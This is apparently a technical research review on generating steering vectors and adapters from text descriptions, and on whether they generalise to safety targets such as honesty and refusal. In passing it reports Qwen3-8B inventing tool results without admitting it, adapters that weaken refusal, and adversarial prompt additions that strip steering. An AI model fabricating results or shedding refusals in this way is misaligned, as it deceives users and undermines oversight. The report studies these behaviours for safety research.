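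There are two ways to choose the settings for a new concept. The fitted method takes example texts and subtracts the average unit activity without the concept from the average with it. The generator needs only one sentence, and computes

g = tanh(r + U·σ(V·e)).

Here e is an embedding of the sentence, a list of 768 numbers. The vector r has one entry per unit, measuring how similar the sentence is to that unit's description. The rest is a learned correction, in which σ is a nonlinear function and the matrices U and V pass the embedding through a bottleneck of 32 numbers. Castillo and colleagues trained this correction, which has only about 52,000 parameters, to match fitted vectors for other concepts.

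On held-out concepts, the similarity scores alone (r) had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 to the fitted vector, and the correction raised this to 0.41. At 0.41, if the generated and fitted vectors have the same length, an operator would have to scale the generated one up 2.4 times to move activations as far in the fitted direction. The scaled vector would also move them at right angles to that direction, by 2.2 times the fitted vector's length.

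Still, 0.41 is far above chance. Two random directions in 844 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the raw similarity scores were no better than a typical random vector's, and the corrected ones were much better. However, some of the improvement may not come from the description. If the fitted vectors for different concepts share a component, a generator could raise its cosine by outputting that component for every sentence. Comparing each generated vector with the average training vector would show how much of the 0.41 is specific to the concept.

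Castillo and colleagues also measured how well each vector steered the model. They used 100 AxBench labels held out of every stage of training, with ten instructions per label. One label is "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures". The scores below are averages out of 2 at the steering strength that gave the highest concept score. Without steering, the concept score was about 0.27.

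| Control vector | Cosine to fitted vector | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores only | 0.03 | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| With learned correction | 0.41 | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Fitted to examples | 1 | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |

For the concept score, the transfer ratio of the corrected generator is (1.14 − 0.27)/(1.31 − 0.27), or 0.84. The uncorrected similarity scores reach 0.80, even though they are almost perpendicular to the fitted vector. The correction therefore improved fluency more than the concept score. Cosine similarity is a poor guide to steering strength here, probably because several units have related meanings, so different settings can evoke the same concept. Steering vectors in ordinary models have a similar ambiguity, so a developer should not accept or reject a generated honesty vector because of its cosine similarity to a fitted one.

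The ratio also depends on strength. At the next lower strength, the generated vector scored 1.04 and the fitted one 1.00, a ratio of about 1.05. The fitted vector was still improving at the highest strength tested, so the ratio of 0.84 may overstate how well the generator would compare at higher strengths.

A channel separate from the prompt is clearly useful for safety targets because users may try to argue a model out of them. Castillo and colleagues used a language model to search for additions to the user's prompt that would remove the steered concept from the reply. Mancelle-3B, steered by the generated vectors, kept 88% of its concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B, steered by a prompt, kept 26%. Attackers who could write directly into the model's activations weakened the channel about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. The method also requires pretraining a model for it, so it cannot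 be added to an existing one.

### One adapter for every description

Jafari and colleagues tested MetaSteer further from its training data. They attached its single shared rank-16 adapter to the four attention matrices in every layer and put the description in the prompt under its own heading.

They train the adapter by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies. For a prompt x and description s, let y⁺ be a reply that contains the concept and y⁻ one that does not. Define

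ρ(y) = log p_adapted(y | x, s) − log p_base(y | x, s),

which measures how much the adapter has raised the probability of a reply. The loss is

−log σ(0.1·[ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)]), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)),

and it falls as the adapter favors y⁺ over y⁻.

The way Jafari and colleagues build these pairs limits what the adapter can learn. For a given prompt, every description has the same y⁻, a reply with no added concept. The adapter learns to prefer replies that contain the described concept, but no pair penalizes a plausible misreading of the description. For honesty, a useful pair would contrast an honest reply with one that merely sounds honest. Reply length is also a confounder. In the data for the Llama and Qwen models, preferred replies average 352 characters and the others 652, so the adapter would lower its loss by favoring short replies in general.

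Jafari and colleagues split 21,028 descriptions for those models into 15,771 for training, 2,102 for validation and 3,155 for testing, all paired with the same 142 instructions. The main published scores come from outside benchmarks, however, so this split alone does not establish that the benchmark targets were new. AxBench's standard test labels and the training labels for the Llama and Qwen models both come from Gemma features, so they could overlap. The adapters for the Gemma models were trained on labels from a Llama autoencoder, which makes exact repeats less likely but does not rule out near-synonyms.

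On AxBench, MetaSteer beat prompting on all six models, scoring 1.51 against 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.52 against 1.24 on Gemma-2-9B. These scores are not comparable with HyperSteer's 0.608 and 0.934, because they match the harmonic mean of the three average scores, while AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages the results. If half the replies contain the concept perfectly, half omit it, and all are otherwise perfect, the three averages are 1, 2 and 2. Their harmonic mean is 1.5, but AxBench's method gives 1. On Gemma-2-2B, MetaSteer also followed the user's instruction less well than prompting did (1.47 against 1.77), so some of its gain in concept score came with a loss in instruction following.

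Other benchmarks tested targets that probably belong to new families. For the description "Respond in {Language}", MetaSteer beat the strongest reference method on all six models, by 0.7 to 9.9 points out of 100. Penman's adapter failed when asked for Italian, but MetaSteer has an easier task because the whole language model processes the request and may already be able to follow it. The experiment lacked a control using the same prompt template without the adapter. On a personality benchmark, both MetaSteer and the reference scored above 4.8 out of 5 on every model, leaving almost no room for a difference.

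The economic game tests are more demanding because the description has to change a decision as well as the wording. Jafari and colleagues steered models toward anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness in games about dividing money, then checked whether each emotion shifted offers and acceptances in the same direction as it does in people. A match received two points, an ambiguous shift one, and a mismatch none, for a maximum of 30. MetaSteer scored between 15 and 22 on the six models, and the reference method between 11 and 18. Random guessing between the two directions would score 15 on average, so these scores are weak evidence that the emotions had their intended effect on decisions.

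Jafari and colleagues tested MetaSteer on steering models toward selfish, antisocial or prosocial goals in social scenarios. It raised the average goal-achievement score on five of six models, for example from 45.4 to 49.9 on Llama-3.1-8B. These goals are the closest of its targets to safety behaviors, and the gains are modest. They did not test honesty as a target and used the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA only to check for side effects. They also found that the adapter can weaken refusal.

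In a comparison across 150 concepts, MetaSteer changed activations in directions similar to difference-of-means vectors for global changes, such as a new language or output format. The directions were less similar for changes that depend on context, such as how to frame an argument. Honesty and safety refusal seem closer to the context-dependent group. If so, a generator's success with languages and formats would overestimate how well it handles honesty and refusal.

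### A truthfulness gain on a trained target

*UniSteer* includes a direct test of truthfulness, but truthfulness was already among its training targets. The system uses flow matching, a method that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Here the data are activations. Training takes an activation a₁ from a text with a known description, such as "Be evil", and mixes it with random noise a₀:

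a_t = (1 − t)·a₀ + t·a₁, for t between 0 and 1.

A network receives a_t, t, the description, the layer and the token position, and learns to predict a₁ − a₀, the direction from the noise to the activation. Following its predictions from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into an activation typical of the description.

The system steers the model by editing its existing activation with flow inversion. It moves the activation partway back toward noise under a description of the current behavior, then forward again under the target description. Going further back allows a larger change but keeps less of the original. For TruthfulQA, the system went halfway, to t = 0.5. The edit varies with the activation and its position. For example, when a description specified how the reply should start, edits at the first tokens matched the corresponding steering vector more closely than later edits.

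The training corpus has about 270,000 examples. The paper's appendix lists persona traits, truthfulness, helpfulness, harmlessness, refusal, sycophancy and hallucination among the behaviors covered, and says the mixture was designed to include every family of attributes in the benchmarks. Three of the trained traits, "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, are also test targets. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering toward them raised the average trait score from 5.1 to 81.8 out of 100. This shows strong control over trained targets on new questions, though the average excludes replies the judge rated incoherent.

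The training corpus did not include TruthfulQA's 817 questions, but it did cover the target behavior. The fitted methods in the table were trained on the same corpus. The score is the percentage of replies that a judge model rates both truthful and informative.

| Model | Unsteered | UniSteer | Best fitted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.95 | 68.01 | 72.50 (ODESteer) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.40 | 71.37 | 73.90 (LoReFT) |
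| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.91 | 90.80 | 87.71 (ODESteer) |

UniSteer raised the scores of all three models but ranked first only on the largest. The target is not trivial, since one of the fitted methods, a difference-of-means vector, lowered the score on Qwen2.5-7B to 81.53. The score requires informative replies, so a model cannot improve it by evading every question, but the gain could reflect better recall rather than greater honesty. The experimenters also tuned the strength of the description's influence separately for each model and benchmark, which would rule out a strict zero-shot claim even if truthfulness had been absent from training.

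The same system was also tested on prompts with up to five or up to ten constraints. Its corpus includes prompts with several constraints merged into one description. A reply passed only if it met all the constraints that rules could check. On Qwen2.5-7B, the pass rate stayed at 21.49% with up to five constraints and rose from 10.44% to 13.05% with up to ten. Across the three models, the largest gain was 2.6 percentage points. The system was thus much better at steering toward one trained behavior than at satisfying several requirements at once.

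Retraining the system without examples of truthfulness, hallucination and sycophancy would make TruthfulQA a held-out test, provided the developers also searched the remaining replies for those behaviors. The original training ran on two GPUs, so the experiment would need fairly little compute.

### Activations rebuilt from edited text

A generator can also learn to turn text into activations without a list of target behaviors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studies a pair of models trained on ordinary text. A verbalizer writes an explanation of an activation, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that explanation. After initial supervised training, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the remaining difference.

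Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, uses such a pair to steer reasoning models, which often recheck their work before answering. The aim was to make Qwen3-1.7B continue its solution instead of starting another check:

1. Vitenko took one correct solution and found 35 points just before a paragraph that opened with a marker of doubt, such as "Wait".
2. At each point, the verbalizer explained the activation. The last paragraph of each explanation predicted what text would come next.
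3. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed passage predicting that the derivation would continue.
4. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into activations, and Vitenko subtracted the first from the second.
5. The average of the 35 differences, each scaled to length 1, gave a single steering vector.

During later reasoning, the system adds this vector at paragraph breaks, after a delay of 256 tokens. The added vector is as long as the activation, so this is a strong intervention. On the GSM8K math test, it cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and reduced accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and reduced accuracy by 3.05 points. With a fitted mapping between models and a strength tuned for each one, the same vector cut tokens by 30–35% on Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters.

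These results are notable because the reconstructor had trained on web and chat text, and it recovered only 30% of the variance in activations from reasoning traces, compared with 63% for web and chat text. As with the vectors for Mancelle-3B, geometric accuracy poorly predicted the effect on behavior.

Vitenko also tested the opposite target by editing the explanations to predict doubt and building a second vector from them. This vector did not increase the number of doubt paragraphs, but subtracting the first vector did. The model therefore had a direction for more doubt, which the reconstructor failed to produce from a plausible description.

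The successful vector also suppressed useful checks along with needless ones. A probe (a simple classifier) could predict fairly well from the activations which checks would correct a wrong answer, with an AUC of 0.84 where 0.5 is chance. Yet two attempts to suppress only the needless checks did not improve the tradeoff between length and accuracy, and on competition problems accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size. Safety refusal poses the same difficulty, because the activations may contain the information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones even if a fixed vector does not use it.

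It is also unclear whether the reconstructor would work with a description written by a person. Vitenko's replacement passages imitate the verbalizer's style and are inserted into its explanations, and Vitenko did not test generic hand-written text. The training objective gives some reason for doubt because it rewards explanations that help rebuild an activation, even if they describe it inaccurately. Bazzani and Mossing report that explanations often contain false claims. During longer training, the reconstruction reward kept improving while the explanations became less useful for identifying a text's historical period or the method behind a math answer.

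Their experiments do suggest a way to look for an honesty vector. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which mark the content as invented. An experimenter could change such a phrase, rebuild activations from the original and edited explanations, and add the difference to the model's activations, as Vitenko did for doubt. The experimenter could then test whether the model admits that the tool failed.

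### Where the results fall on the ladder

The table places each result on the ladder of held-out tests. No result reaches the bottom rung.

| System and test | What the test withheld | Rung | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, seen labels | Prompts | Prompts | 0.742 on Gemma-2-2B, 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B |
| UniSteer, TruthfulQA | Questions; truthfulness was a trained target | Prompts | 85.91 to 90.80 on Qwen2.5-7B |
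| UniSteer, several constraints | Test prompts, probably with new sets of constraints | Combination | Gains of 0 to 2.6 points |
| HyperSteer, new labels | 500 labels from the training pool, and prompts | Target from a trained family | 0.608 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.934 on Gemma-2-9B |
| Mancelle-3B, sentence to control vector | 100 AxBench labels | Target from a trained family | Transfer ratio of about 0.84 for the concept score |
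| MetaSteer, AxBench | Prompts; possible overlap in labels | Prompts, or target from a trained family | 1.51 to 1.62 on six models |
| MetaSteer, languages, emotions and social goals | Probably the whole kind of target | Family, if no training label covers it | Gains on most models; emotion scores close to chance |
| VERS, fewer checks | Any training on steering; strength tuned on the task | Family, but not strictly zero-shot | 45.8% fewer tokens on GSM8K; the edit for more doubt failed |

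## Experiments that generate adapter weights from descriptions

An adapter suits safety targets better than a constant steering vector because it can make a model more likely to refuse harmful prompts without changing how it responds to others. Several systems now generate adapters from text. The best known, Text-to-LoRA, recovers almost 90% of the gain from adapters fitted to each test benchmark, but most of that gain does not depend on the description. The most direct safety experiment, Compliance2LoRA, tested combinations of safety policies that were withheld from training, but it trained on every individual policy it tested.

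### From a description to A and B

Ye and Ren (2021), in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, trained a hypernetwork to generate small adapters for the language model BART. On one dataset of unseen tasks, it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning by a relative 11.3%.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, generate low-rank adapters for larger models. As *PRISP* (2026) sets out formally, the output is one pair of matrices, A and B, for every layer that the system adapts:

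1. A frozen text encoder turns the description into an embedding.
2. The system joins the embedding to learned codes for the layer and for the type of weight matrix.
3. A small network turns the joined vector into the entries of A and B.

For a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the network has to output about 65,000 numbers.

*Zhyper* needs only eight. All descriptions share the same A and B, and the hypernetwork outputs a scaling factor for each of the eight rank-one pieces that make up their product:

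c₁a₁b₁ + c₂a₂b₂ + … + c₈a₈b₈,

where aᵢ is a column of A and bᵢ is a row of B. Like a linear steering-vector generator, *Zhyper* therefore cannot produce a change outside the span of its eight pieces, whatever the description. Text-to-LoRA can in principle output any rank-8 adapter, although nothing guarantees that it outputs the right one.

Some text-to-adapter systems are designed to teach a model what a text says rather than to change its behavior. *SHINE* (2026) trains its generator so that the adapted model can answer questions about a text that is no longer in its prompt. If the text is an essay on honesty, the model can meet this objective by accurately reporting what the essay says, even if it still lies.

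### What the description adds on unseen benchmarks

Text-to-LoRA's training set has 479 tasks, such as answering physics questions and solving math word problems. *Zhyper* reuses this set and reports that each task has 128 descriptions and that ten datasets were excluded because they overlapped with the test benchmarks. The ten benchmarks cover science questions, common sense, math and code. The benchmark datasets are therefore new, but the training set includes tasks similar to at least some of them, so the test belongs on the rung for new targets from a trained family.

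*LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary of the work, gives these average accuracies for the model Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Setup | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| Description added to the prompt | 60.6 | – |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 | 73.9 |
| Separate adapter fitted to each benchmark | – | 75.8 |

On the eight benchmarks with fitted adapters, the transfer ratio is (73.9 − 60.0)/(75.8 − 60.0), or 0.88. Text-to-LoRA also scores 7 points higher than putting the description in the prompt on the full set, whereas HyperSteer did worse than prompting on new AxBench labels.

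The multi-task adapter uses the same weights for every benchmark, yet its ratio is already 0.75. Generating a separate adapter for each description accounts for 2.0 points of Text-to-LoRA's 13.9-point gain on the eight benchmarks, and 1.4 points of its 11.9-point gain on all ten. *Zhyper* reran the comparison and reports 66.4 for Text-to-LoRA, 65.9 for its own system and 65.4 for the multi-task adapter, with no statistically significant difference among the three. Eight scaling factors per matrix do about as well as a generator with 110 million parameters, so these benchmarks probably require little variation between adapters.

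Charakorn and colleagues report in their conference slides that adapters generated from descriptions that did not fit the task scored lower, so the description does have some effect. But the same pattern would appear if the generator had a good default adapter and unsuitable descriptions moved its output away from that default.

Averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. In the *Zhyper* rerun, Text-to-LoRA's ratio is 0.99 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but 0.40 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. HellaSwag accuracy is 49.7 without an adapter, 64.9 with Text-to-LoRA and 87.9 with a fitted adapter. The multi-task adapter scores 63.4, only 1.5 points below Text-to-LoRA, so the description contributed little even on the benchmark with the most room for a specialized adapter.

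This matters more for honesty than for reasoning benchmarks. Training on 479 question-answering and text-processing tasks plausibly makes a model better at other such tasks whatever the description says, but there is no obvious reason it would stop the model from repeating a user's false belief. An honesty gain would have to come almost entirely from the part of the adapter that depends on the description, and that part added one or two points here.

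### Copying adapters and training on tasks

Developers can train an adapter generator in two ways. In reconstruction training, they first fit a separate adapter to each training task, then teach the generator to reproduce each adapter's weights from the task's description. End-to-end training doesn't require stored adapters. Developers attach the generated adapter to the frozen language model, measure the model's error on the task's reference answers, and pass the gradient back through the model into the generator.

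Reconstruction works well on the tasks it copies. Charakorn and colleagues trained Text-to-LoRA on nine fitted adapters and found that the copies matched the originals on their own test sets. It transfers much less well, as the scores on unseen targets show:

| Unseen targets | No adapter | Text-to-LoRA, reconstruction | Text-to-LoRA, end to end | Fitted adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning benchmarks | 55.8 | 61.8 | 66.3 | – |
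| Web domains | 22.9 | 16.3 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Six language tasks | 34.7 | 35.2 | – | 96.0 |

The two trained scores in the top row come from The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*. The web result comes from *Don't Retrain, Remix*, in which Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino (2026) trained web-browsing agents on some kinds of site and tested them on another, such as news. The copied adapters made the agent worse than having no adapter, with a transfer ratio of −0.62. End-to-end training achieved a ratio of 0.23, but its average score matched that of a single ordinary adapter trained on the other sites, so generating an adapter for the new site brought no benefit.

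Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAGen*, ran the language-task comparison and explain why copying transfers badly. Many pairs of matrices give the same adapter, since for any invertible matrix R,

AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B).

Suppose A and B are single numbers, and two tasks with nearly identical descriptions both need AB = 6. One training run produces A = 2 and B = 3, and the other produces A = −2 and B = −3, so both adapters work. A generator trained to minimize squared error on A and B will output their average, A = 0 and B = 0, for a description midway between the two, and the resulting adapter has no effect. End-to-end training avoids this because its loss depends only on the adapted model's behavior.

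Real adapters show the same ambiguity. In a library of 112 adapters, Huang and colleagues found that tasks with similar descriptions had similar products AB, but the similarity of the separate matrices barely correlated with the similarity of the descriptions. They trained their generator, LoRAGen, to match the product. Compared with plain reconstruction, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points on trained tasks and by 3.6 points on unseen ones, from 36.6% to 40.2%.

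LoRAGen still achieved only a very small share of what was possible on the six unseen tasks, with a transfer ratio of 0.09, although it nearly equaled the fitted adapters on tasks from its training set. Text-to-LoRA, trained by reconstruction in the same experiment, dropped from about 0.88 on trained tasks to 0.01 on unseen ones. High scores on trained tasks don't require the description, since a plain average of adapters scored 95.8% on seven of them, compared with 96.2% for the fitted adapters. The generators had 136 training tasks, far fewer than the 479 in the original Text-to-LoRA experiment. Charakorn and colleagues found that more training tasks improve zero-shot scores under end-to-end training.

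### Distance from the training tasks

According to The Decoder, Text-to-LoRA does better the closer a new task is to its training tasks, and it still does worse than fitted adapters on complex tasks unlike those it trained on. Ishmam and colleagues saw a similar dependence in their system, WebMix, which keeps a set of adapters, each fitted to one kind of site. A small network takes a description of the new site and outputs one mixing weight per adapter. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a blend of the trained adapters.

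WebMix averaged 33.8% on unseen domains, the same as agents trained on those domains. This is not a strict zero-shot result, because an unadapted agent first made a short visit to the new site to attempt one training task, and the description drew on that task's instructions and a reference procedure with the answer removed. Without the visit, the average was 29.2%, which still beats Text-to-LoRA. The gain over an unadapted agent was 26 points on the news site but only about 5 on the encyclopedia and the shop. Ishmam and colleagues attribute such differences to how similar each site is to the training sites.

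The success of such a restricted design is discouraging for generalization to distant targets. Limiting the generator to blends of stored adapters helps when the new target resembles the old ones, because a blend of working adapters usually works. But if every stored adapter concerns formats and topics, there is no evident way to blend them into an adapter for honesty. A generator with more freedom needs more training targets before it can use that freedom well.

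Cultural values resemble safety behaviors more than benchmark accuracy does, because a description of a culture should change which answer the model favors. *Zhyper* conditions a model on such descriptions and reports better generalization to out-of-domain settings. Those settings could include new questions about a culture seen in training or a culture absent from training, but only an absent culture would be a held-out target. Even then, the system could do well by blending cultures seen in training.

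In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) generate an adapter for each user. Their hypernetwork reads examples of a user's requests and preferred replies, so a new user is a held-out target but the test is not zero-shot. It compresses the examples into an embedding and then into k numbers, from which it builds the adapter matrices A and B. A and B are each a weighted sum of k learned matrices. The method should therefore work well for a person whose writing resembles a mixture of the training users, but it can't produce the right adapter for someone whose style needs a matrix outside those sums, however many examples they supply.

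Augenstein and colleagues train their hypernetwork end to end. For each training user, they feed one batch of examples into the hypernetwork and measure the error on a separate batch, which favors adapters that work on the user's other requests. They also train the adapted model to imitate a teacher model that has the examples in its prompt, which they describe as highly beneficial. The resulting adapters match or exceed both prompting and per-user fine-tuning in quality.

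The same method could supply training data for thousands of behaviors, since a developer can put any description in a prompt and record the replies. However, the generator would reproduce the teacher's errors in following those descriptions. For example, if the prompt "answer honestly" mainly makes the teacher sound frank, the generated adapters will mainly have that effect too.

### Safety policies as descriptions

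*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) generates an adapter from a set of written safety policies. It uses eight policies, covering harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property. Each policy states an objective and a few rules, such as when to refuse and when to offer general information instead. A company might need different subsets of the policies for users of different ages or in different countries, and there are 256 possible subsets, too many to have a separate model for each.

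A frozen encoder turns each policy into an embedding, and attention layers combine the embeddings into one vector. An attention mask can switch off any policy by hiding its embedding from those layers. A small network then turns the combined vector into A and B matrices. Unlike Text-to-LoRA, this method uses the same matrices in every layer of the model.

To create training data, Pathmanathan and Huang take a harmful prompt with a known category and have the model answer it four times, with different policies in its context: all eight, all except the relevant one, only the relevant one, and none. They then remove the policies from the prompt and train the generator so that the adapted model gives the reply that belongs to each mask. A second stage uses preference pairs:

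| Policies switched on | Preferred reply: policies in context | Rejected reply: policies in context |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | All eight | All except the relevant one |
| All except the relevant one | All except the relevant one | All eight |
| Only the relevant one | Only the relevant one | None |
| None | None | Only the relevant one |

The preference reverses when the mask changes, so the model cannot lower its loss just by favoring one style of reply. MetaSteer's training pairs, which have one rejected reply per prompt, do not include this reversal.

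The table below shows how two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1 responded to new prompts with all eight policies switched on. It gives the share of replies that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated safe.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Policies in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Separate fine-tuned model | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 0.901 | 0.976 |

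The adapters make these models safer with much shorter inputs. On the 7B model, queries averaged 577 tokens, compared with 2,082 when the policies were in the prompt. But only the prompts were new. Every policy was in the training set, so the result doesn't test generalization to held-out policies. Pathmanathan and Huang also do not report how often the adapted models refuse harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would score 1.0.

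Much of the improvement does not depend on the relevant policy. With that policy switched off, models that had completed only the supervised stage still scored 0.839 and 0.909, roughly two-thirds of the way from the unadapted scores to the final ones, though the comparison is rough because the final scores include preference training. The models probably still improved because in this condition they learned from replies written under the other seven policies, most of which also call for refusals. As with Text-to-LoRA's multi-task adapter, a large shared benefit could be mistaken for successful use of the description.

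### Pairs of policies absent from training

The training masks never switched off exactly two policies. Pathmanathan and Huang used this gap to test new combinations of misinformation, privacy and sexual content. A judge model read the reasoning that preceded each reply and marked, for each policy, whether the reasoning discussed it. The table gives the number of replies whose reasoning did so, for the 7B model:

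| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

In every row, the counts for both masked policies fall by 32% to 77%. The generator can therefore combine two deletions it learned separately, which shows generalization on the combination rung. The result provides little evidence about how it would handle an untrained policy, because the system had already learned what switching off each of the three policies should do.

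In the last row, the number of replies whose reasoning discusses misinformation also rises from 266 to 359, a shift of 34% in the paper's table, even though the misinformation policy stayed on. The generator may not be the cause. When Pathmanathan and Huang removed the same two policies from the prompt instead, the misinformation count rose 64% on the 1.5B model and fell 36% on the 7B model. With separately fine-tuned models, it rose 49% and fell 32%, while with Compliance2LoRA it fell 20% on the 1.5B model. The shifts are large and inconsistent across all three methods, so the count is probably a noisy measure, and the paper gives no error estimates for it.

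One possible cause is that the model cites a different policy. In a published example, a user asks the model to arrange a meeting for sex. With all policies on, the model refuses and cites the rule on sexual content in its reasoning. With the privacy and sexual-content policies off, it still refuses, but cites harassment and violence instead.

In a contrasting example, the model first refuses a request for details of a celebrity's drug addiction, mainly because of the self-harm policy. With the misinformation and privacy policies switched off, it answers, even though the self-harm policy is still on. Counting the replies that discuss a policy would not reveal that the mask had weakened one it was meant to leave alone. The counts can also include replies that mention policies without applying them, as in a third example where the model lists every policy by name in its reasoning and concludes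 that none applies. Pathmanathan and Huang report only these counts for the masked pairs, so the effect on the safety of the replies is unknown.

These experiments do not test a wholly new policy. The appendix lists the eight trained policies and a ninth entry, "benign", which tells the model that it may answer a safe prompt. The design would allow such a test, because the encoder accepts any text. But the generator was trained on one fixed text per policy, and with only eight texts it could fit the training data perfectly by treating their embeddings as arbitrary labels. Text-to-LoRA used 479 tasks with 128 descriptions of each, which encourages a generator far more strongly to learn what the words mean.

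Intellectual property would be a convenient policy to withhold, since it accounts for only 3.4% of the training data. The developers would have to delete those prompts and also regenerate the "all eight" replies to every other prompt, because the model had that policy in its context when it wrote them. They would also need to run the adapter with the withheld policy switched off, to separate that policy's effect from the general safety gain. Honesty would be harder to withhold. The misinformation policy requires the model to refuse to make knowingly false statements and to disclose the limits of its knowledge, so a developer would have to remove that policy too before calling honesty a held-out target.

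## Instruction-following models given safety rules they were not trained on

The simplest way to control a model with a description is to put the description in its prompt. Developers fine-tune the model to obey many descriptions and then try new ones. This method uses no generator, but it raises the same question about held-out targets. In one experiment, which has not yet been done with generators, developers removed whole categories of safety rules from training and then tested the model on them. Training improved control almost as much for the missing categories as for the trained ones. However, the held-out rules mostly permitted the model to discuss something, and later experiments found that models often fail to follow rules that were described to them but never demonstrated.

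### Held-out tasks and misleading instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a 137-billion-parameter model called FLAN on about 60 language datasets, each rewritten as instructions. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and, for each cluster they tested, trained a separate model without it. They also left out closely related clusters, so the model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was not trained on paraphrasing either. The test therefore belongs on the family rung of the ladder of held-out tests.

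FLAN beat the larger GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets. Its scores on held-out clusters generally rose as Wei and colleagues added training clusters, and had not leveled off at seven. But instruction tuning worsened performance on held-out clusters for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

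Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, got similar results from T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four kinds of task held out of its training. Training on more prompt wordings per dataset raised the typical score on held-out tasks and made scores vary less with the wording.

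The models may have earned these scores without using the instructions as written. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave T0++, a version of T0 with more training data, pairs of sentences from an inference test. It scored 78% both when the prompt asked whether the first sentence justified the second and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" A model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7% on the second prompt. T0++ still scored 72% when an irrelevant remark about Middle English replaced the question. It had apparently recognized the kind of task from the two sentences and the yes-or-no format.

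On average, T0++ did better with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones, and it was the only model in the study to separate all the categories without examples. Today's models are far more capable, but the experiment still shows that a test of descriptions needs unrelated and opposite descriptions as controls. If "answer honestly", an unrelated description and an opposite one all raise a generator's honesty score, the gain does not come from the request for honesty.

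### Safety configurations with new risk categories

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to safety. Its method, CoSAlign, trains a model to follow a safety configuration, which is text in the system prompt that states which kinds of risky content the model may produce. For example, a game studio might allow violence, while a school would not.

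Zhang and colleagues sorted risky prompts into eight categories, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They built training configurations by choosing which categories to allow and inserting them into one of ten handwritten templates. Each training prompt appears with four configurations, some of which allow what it asks for and some of which do not. Language models then write several replies, and a judge model gives each one an error score:

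- 0.1 for each allowed risk in the reply;
- 3 for each disallowed risk;
- 1 if the reply does not address the prompt.

The table applies this to a request for a violent scene, with private information disallowed throughout.

| Reply | Error if violence is allowed | Error if violence is disallowed |
|---|---|---|
| Violent scene | 0.1 | 3 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Violent scene that reveals private information | 3.1 | 6 |

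The preferred reply in a training pair must contain no disallowed risk and have a lower error than the rejected one. The scene is therefore the preferred reply under one configuration, and the refusal is preferred under the other. As with Compliance2LoRA's preference pairs, the model cannot do well by always refusing or always answering. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies and then applied DPO to about 122,000 pairs.

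They measure success with the CoSA-Score. For reply j under configuration i, a judge rates helpfulness h from 0 to 1 and sets f to 1 if the reply obeys the configuration and to −1 if it does not. With N configurations and M prompts for each, the score is

(1/NM) · Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ · fᵢⱼ.

The printed formula leaves out the division by M, but the published scores fit an average over prompts. Helpful replies raise the score if they obey the configuration and lower it if they do not, while refusals add nothing.

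For the held-out test, Zhang and colleagues removed the weapons, drugs and sexual content categories from training. Every row of the table is for Llama-3.1-8B with the configuration in the prompt.

| Model | CoSA-Score, seen configurations | CoSA-Score, unseen configurations | Helpful but unsafe replies, unseen configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.9% |
| Standard Llama with five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 3.0% |
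| Llama with its safety training removed | −0.094 | −0.120 | 31.9% |
| Llama trained with CoSAlign | 0.408 | 0.293 | 8.0% |

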